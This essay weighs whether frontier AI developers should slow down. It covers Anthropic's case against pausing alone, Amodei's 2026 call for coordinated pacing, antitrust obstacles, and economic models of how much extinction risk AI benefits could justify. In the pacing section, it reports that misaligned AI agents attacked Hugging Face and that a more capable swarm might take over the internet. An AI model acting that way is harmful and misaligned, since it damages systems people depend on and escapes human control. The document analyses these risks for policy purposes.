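### Would the world be less safe without a careful developer?

The main argument that it would is the one Anthropic gave for dropping its earlier promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote in its policy that this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

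There are good reasons for this view. Some safety research requires access to the most capable models, and companies that don't sell such models may not be able to afford it. Practices also spread more easily once a successful company has shown that they are affordable. In his November essay, Amodei uses a world without Anthropic as the baseline, saying its founders thought the company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with that world.

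But he concedes in the same essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that a company pulls others upward most strongly when it leads. So Anthropic could do most to make its rivals careful when it leads, but that is also when it speeds them up most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race. That weakens the claim that the least careful developers would set the pace, because Anthropic is currently one of the developers setting it. If Anthropic stopped, the frontier might move more slowly for a while, even if the remaining developers were less careful.

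Any developer can also use this argument if it believes it is more careful than the competitor behind it, and five developers who all believe this will all continue. In ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, says many of the safety researchers he knows feel that their companies are trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which risks taking part in enormous harm.

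Anthropic has limited how far it will use the argument. If it clearly leads with a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, it promises to delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments that their models are safe, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is both the most dangerous case and the one a company is most likely to face. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but doesn't commit to it.

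On balance, the claim is plausible for a company if its rivals demonstrably copy its practices and would quickly take over its customers. It is weaker for a company that pushes the frontier forward. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic to find out which effect is larger.

### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been badly misaligned, so a more capable swarm of such agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

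He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

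Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

The argument for carrying on while others do assumes that rivals' behaviour is fixed, whereas a call for coordination assumes that it can change. This adds a fifth baseline, the same industry moving more slowly, and Amodei evidently thinks the present pace compares badly with it. In the example of the five labs, suppose a slower pace would lose a tenth of the benefit and avoid a quarter of the harm. The industry would then bring 108 of benefit and 99 of harm, so its net benefit would rise from minus 12 to plus 9. A lab whose presence is worth plus 2 at the present pace would have no reason to be proud of that figure if it could help to bring about the slower pace.

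Amodei doesn't accept a world without AI as a baseline. He writes that not building the technology would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. These are different comparisons, because people would lose the benefits but also escape the risks if nobody built AI. If an authoritarian state built it, some of the benefits might still arrive, along with risks that could be worse. An opponent of building AI can fairly ask which outcome Amodei expects.

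His proposal quickly attracted support. ABC News reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to adopt one part of it, the embedded evaluators, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter on being able to control the pace of frontier development, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and an agreed slowdown could also protect the leading company's position.

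American competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on pace, and Altman had written that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including those two. Antitrust law may therefore prevent companies from solving the problem of the five labs by agreement.

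Legislation would avoid this difficulty, and in November Amodei proposed that it include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. A speed limit on every American developer would remove much of the excuse that a domestic rival would go faster, but it wouldn't bind developers in China. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

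Anthropic's six-week delay, announced on 30 November, is a small test of whether a company can slow down alone. If rivals use the time to overtake it with models that have weaker safeguards, that will support the company's fear of pausing alone. If rivals also slow down, or if little changes, other developers will find it harder to argue that they can't wait.

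## How much benefit could offset a chance of human extinction

Whether slowing AI down is worth the lost benefit depends partly on how much benefit could make up for a chance that everyone dies. Posner priced the destruction of the Earth at $600 trillion, but a fixed price works badly for a technology that might multiply everyone's income, because richer people get less from each extra dollar and have more to lose by dying. Economists therefore measure both the benefit and the danger in utility, a number that represents how good a person's life is.

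### The simplest version

Suppose AI permanently multiplies everyone's yearly consumption by k, but there is a one-off probability δ that it kills everyone. Let u be the utility of a year of life, and let death count as zero. The gamble raises average utility if

(1 − δ) × u(after) > u(before)

The highest acceptable risk is therefore the gain in utility divided by the new utility:

δ* = (u(after) − u(before)) ÷ u(after)

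Using this formula requires knowing how much people value being alive compared with what they consume. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts from the usual value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which comes to about $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

The other input is how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call relative risk aversion, or γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. At higher values each doubling adds less than the last. With k equal to 1 today, the three cases Jones uses are

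- γ = 1: u = 6 + ln k
- γ = 2: u = 7 − 1/k
- γ = 3: u = 6.5 − 1/(2k²)

All three start at 6. The second can never rise above 7, or the third above 6.5, however rich people become.

| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption rises by 1% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Doubles | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Rises tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Rises without limit | Approaches 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

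For a single model that raises consumption by 1%, γ hardly matters. A 1% rise is worth $400 a year to someone who consumes $40,000 a year. If a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, it is worth $240,000 to that person, and 0.17% of that is also about $400.

For very large gains, the acceptable extinction risk depends mainly on γ. At γ = 2, unlimited wealth raises utility only from 6 to 7, so nobody should accept more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction to get it. The UK Treasury's value of 1.3, used in an earlier example to weight gains to rich and poor people, measures the same kind of curvature. At γ = 1.3, the highest acceptable risk is 9.4% for a doubling of wealth and 21.7% for a tenfold rise.

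These limits are based only on people now alive and are calibrated to Americans. People with different incomes should accept different risks. At γ = 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year should accept up to a 16.7% risk to double it, while someone who consumes $80,000 should accept only 3.7%. Utility at γ = 2 falls to zero at about $5,700 a year and is negative below that, so the formula implies that billions of people have lives worse than death. This is a good reason not to use this calibration for the whole world.

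### Jones's two models

In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10%, about five times the usual rate of US growth, and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

1% × (value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption) < 10%

People should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. That happens sooner when γ is high, because the value of life then rises faster as people get richer.

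| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should never start using AI, whichever of the three values of γ is right. Starting would be worthwhile only if life were worth less than five times consumption, and it is already worth six times. With logarithmic utility, raising the yearly risk by one percentage point therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

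His second model has a one-off risk when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years.

| Highest acceptable one-off risk | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
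|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, the limit for infinite consumption is 7.1%, half the 14.3% in the simple version. In this model, people would have become richer even without AI, so AI adds less.

### Why longer lives matter more than higher income

A person who is already comfortable gets little from a second fortune, but a second century of life may be as good as the first. Jones puts it that deaths prevented and deaths from extinction are "in the same units". If consumption stays constant, the value of the future is proportional to

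1 ÷ (discount rate + yearly death rate)

Jones uses a discount rate of 1%, after allowing for births. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the sum of the two rates from 2% to 1.5%. The acceptable risk of extinction is then 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, even with no rise in income.

The same pattern holds for smaller gains. A model that permanently prevented 1% of all deaths would lower the death rate from 1% to 0.99%, which would justify a one-off extinction risk of up to 0.5%. That is three times the limit for a model that raised consumption by 1%. A developer with good evidence that its model will prevent deaths therefore has a much stronger case for accepting some risk than one whose model only makes people richer. But Jones assumes that AI would halve the death rate and doesn't estimate how likely that is.

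### Future generations and discounting

Counting future generations doesn't always lower the limit on acceptable extinction risk. If AI also doubled the consumption of every later generation, its gains and possible losses would grow in the same proportion, and the limit would stay at 10.4%. The limit falls if later generations would have become rich without AI, because they would gain little from it but still lose everything if humanity died out.

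Suppose AI doubles the consumption of people now alive and makes no difference to later generations unless it kills everyone. With logarithmic utility, the largest chance of extinction that this benefit could offset depends on the total weight given to later generations.

| Welfare of future generations, compared with people now alive | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Not counted | 10.4% |
| Equal | 5.5% |
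| 10 times as large | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.012% |

The discount rate largely determines which row applies. A high rate makes people born centuries from now count for almost nothing. If they count fully and humanity could last a million years, waiting a century gives up only 0.01% of the future. On this view, waiting is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points.

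In Jones's second model, lowering the discount rate cuts the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises this limit from 30.4% to 91.2%. After this change, the discount rate and death rate add up to 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI counts eleven times as much as the future without it.

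The 91.2% figure is a poor guide to policy because most of the gain behind it comes from people who would otherwise never have existed. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The acceptable risk is then 50%, which is still very high but depends on a simpler claim about the value of long lives.

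### When AI lowers other risks

Humanity could also die out without AI, for example in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose the chance of extinction from these other causes is 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. If AI removed that risk completely, it could carry a one-off extinction risk of about 9.5% without making humanity less likely to survive the century.

Even then, waiting may be better than going ahead at once. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from deploying very capable AI with the other risks that build up during a delay. If those other risks add 0.1 percentage points a year and research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to about 1%. At that point, another year of research removes only as much risk as the delay adds.

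Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The result depends on AI reducing the other dangers, but AI could increase them instead, for example by helping people design viruses.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that expected losses can be infinite even when every particular disaster is unlikely. This happens if utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero and the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as disasters get worse. He called this result the dismal theorem.

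Suppose γ = 2 and utility has no floor for death, so that utility is −1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. Suppose also that each tenfold drop in consumption is a tenth as likely as the one before.

| Consumption lost | Probability | Loss of utility | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 0.099 |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 999 | 0.0999 |

Every further row adds about 0.1, so the total has no limit. If each row were a hundred times less likely than the last, the total would settle at about 0.1. An analyst could tell these two cases apart only by knowing the probabilities of disasters that have never happened. Weitzman argued that limited data can't rule out an unlimited total, because the probabilities themselves are uncertain.

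Taken literally, the theorem would require society to give up almost everything to reduce such a risk. William Nordhaus replied that it holds only under special assumptions about probabilities and utility, and that people don't behave as if a tiny chance of ruin were infinitely bad. Robert Pindyck showed that if analysts limit how much an extra dollar can be worth to a desperate person, these slowly falling probabilities don't necessarily justify more spending than ordinary ones.

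Weitzman suggested capping the loss with something like a statistical value for the life of civilisation. Jones's models have such a cap because they count death as zero, so a person with today's consumption would lose 6 units a year from extinction. The cap keeps the total finite, but the result then depends on where the analyst sets it.

The theorem also can't be used to choose between building AI and not building it if both could lead to extreme disasters, because comparing two infinite losses gives no answer. In practice, it means that an analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes, or assigns them a convenient probability, may get almost any result.

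### Bostrom on the people who die waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die without such AI.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence works as hoped, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it therefore raises average life expectancy if

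(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any δ below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting may still be better if safety research is making progress. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate, 1 in 40, and m₁ the rate after success, 1 in 1,400. If r is the rate at which research reduces the risk from AI, Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch once that risk has fallen to

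(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

If safety research progresses slowly, waiting is less worthwhile, because people keep dying while the risk hardly changes. In a more detailed version of the analysis, Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret projects or become permanent.

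Discounting makes a large difference because most of the benefit arrives centuries from now. At the 3% discount rate used in the tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people should launch at a 20% risk but never at 50% if safety makes no progress. By the same formula, the highest acceptable risk is 44%, compared with 97% without discounting.

Bostrom's basic calculation also takes for granted that a successful launch delivers the 1,400 years. Suppose it might instead leave life expectancy at 40.

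| Chance that success brings 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | With a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 10% | 77% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, a 1% chance of an extremely long life would justify a 25% risk of killing everyone. This resembles Weitzman's problem, except that an enormous but unlikely gain dominates the result instead of an enormous but unlikely loss. The 1,400 years of life are also a benefit supported only by an argument, like the decades of medical progress that Amodei forecasts within a few years.

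### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom counts only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. In a footnote, he says the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Under his simplest formula, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. The same is true in Jones's models. But the surviving 3% could have descendants, so anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the 97% chance of extinction is worse.

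In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom makes a related complaint that Bostrom considers people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. Many people want humanity to continue and would not accept a large risk of extinction in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, and he calls the stated limits of Bostrom's paper a way to deny responsibility for its apparent recommendation.

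In a reply to readers of the online version, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that this way of counting is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it is worth working out separately because it may be one part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that the 97% can't serve as a limit for policy.

Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom could answer that they had no technology with a realistic chance of providing it. The strength of that answer today depends on the chance in the table above, which nobody has measured.

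Even if all these objections are correct, people would still die because of delay, which is a reason against both long waits and a strict risk ceiling.

### Racing and the division of computing power

Jones and Bostrom ask what society should choose, but competing companies make the decisions. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three companies during a period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company gains from reaching that point first but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

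In the main example, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. Gan took the 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates. The results show how much competition could matter under those assumptions.

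At 170,000 deaths a day, about 264 million people would die during the extra 51 months, a loss Bostrom would emphasise. If AI could have prevented all of those deaths and the catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay would save lives overall if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 3.3 percentage points. In Gan's example, it lowers the risk by 71 points.

Whether the benefits could ever be large enough also depends on the size of the risk. At γ = 2, a 75% risk is far above what any gain in income could justify, but a tenfold gain would justify the 4.1% risk. The same technology could therefore fail the net-benefit test if companies race and pass if they follow a common rule. In the model, restraint by one company achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partway.

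Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In the model, the audits can lower the risk by encouraging safety work, but each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

Self-interest can lead companies to show restraint without a binding rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies whose profits would end permanently in a disaster. In its model, both companies race if the danger is low. At intermediate levels, they may either race or slow down together, and at high levels racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide how capable their internal models are, because one can build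 a lead before the other responds.

These companies consider only their own profits, so they may race even when the danger is far too high for everyone else. The fact that real companies are racing is therefore no evidence that the risk is small enough for society to accept.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks who should give up computing power for safety research. At the start, half of a company's computing power goes to improving its models, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Moving some of the customers' share to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder scenario. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth.

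Taking the computing power from capability research, which slows that research, sacrifices less benefit if customers couldn't use much of the computing power that becomes free when the research ends. If they could use nearly all of it, they lose a lot of benefit with every month of delay, and it is better to take the computing power from customers now. Either way, reducing the risk uses up part of the present benefit, so an analyst shouldn't count the full benefit alongside the lower risk. Even the 14% is just below the most that any rise in income could justify at γ = 2.

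*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. A fixed release date cannot adjust if safety research is slower than expected.

### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed. He points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

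In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If a future generation as large as the present population also counts, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output.

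| Change from the main case | Best yearly spending, % of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

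These figures can't justify building AI because, like the safeguard test, they assume people receive the income from AI whether or not they spend money on safety. Accepting the remaining 0.67% risk of extinction would still require a permanent rise in consumption of about 4%, before counting the cost of the safety spending. If AI raised consumption by only 1%, the highest acceptable risk would be 0.17%, so society could buy every worthwhile safeguard and still be better off without AI.

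### How far the estimates of the risk differ

Jones cites a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues about the existential risk from AI. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the averages were above 10%. In a forecasting tournament that ended shortly before ChatGPT came out in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, the median was 0.38%. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

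These people were not all estimating the same event over the same period. Some of the questions include a permanent loss of human control that leaves survivors. But the estimates differ by far too much for definitions alone to explain, and nobody can check them against past extinctions.

Turning the simple formula round gives the permanent rise in consumption that would be needed to justify each level of risk.

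| Estimated risk of extinction | Rise needed at γ = 1 | Rise needed at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3% | 20% | 23% |
| 5% | 37% | 46% |
| 10% | 95% | 200% |
| 75%, as in Gan's main example | About 66 million times today's level | No rise is enough |

People who agree about the benefits, the value of life and the formula can therefore still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about the risk. The conclusion also depends on the estimated benefit. Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain over ten years would justify an extinction risk of at most 0.11%, whereas Anthropic's estimate of about 11% would justify up to 1.7%. The superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38% would therefore be acceptable under Anthropic's estimate but not under Acemoglu's.

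These estimates all concern AI as a whole, but a developer has to judge a single model. Suppose a model raises consumption by 1% and accounts for a hundredth of the total risk. If the total risk is 10%, the model adds 0.1%, which is below the 0.17% limit, but if the total is 20%, it adds 0.2% and exceeds the limit. Nobody has a reliable way to work out one model's share, especially if the main danger comes from the successors it helps to build.

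Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't help, for the same reason as with the pandemic estimates. The average of 0.38%, 5% and 75% is about 27%. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), a tenfold rise in consumption would barely justify that risk, and at γ = 2 no rise would. Without the 75% estimate, the average falls to 2.7%, and a rise of about 20% is enough at either value of γ.
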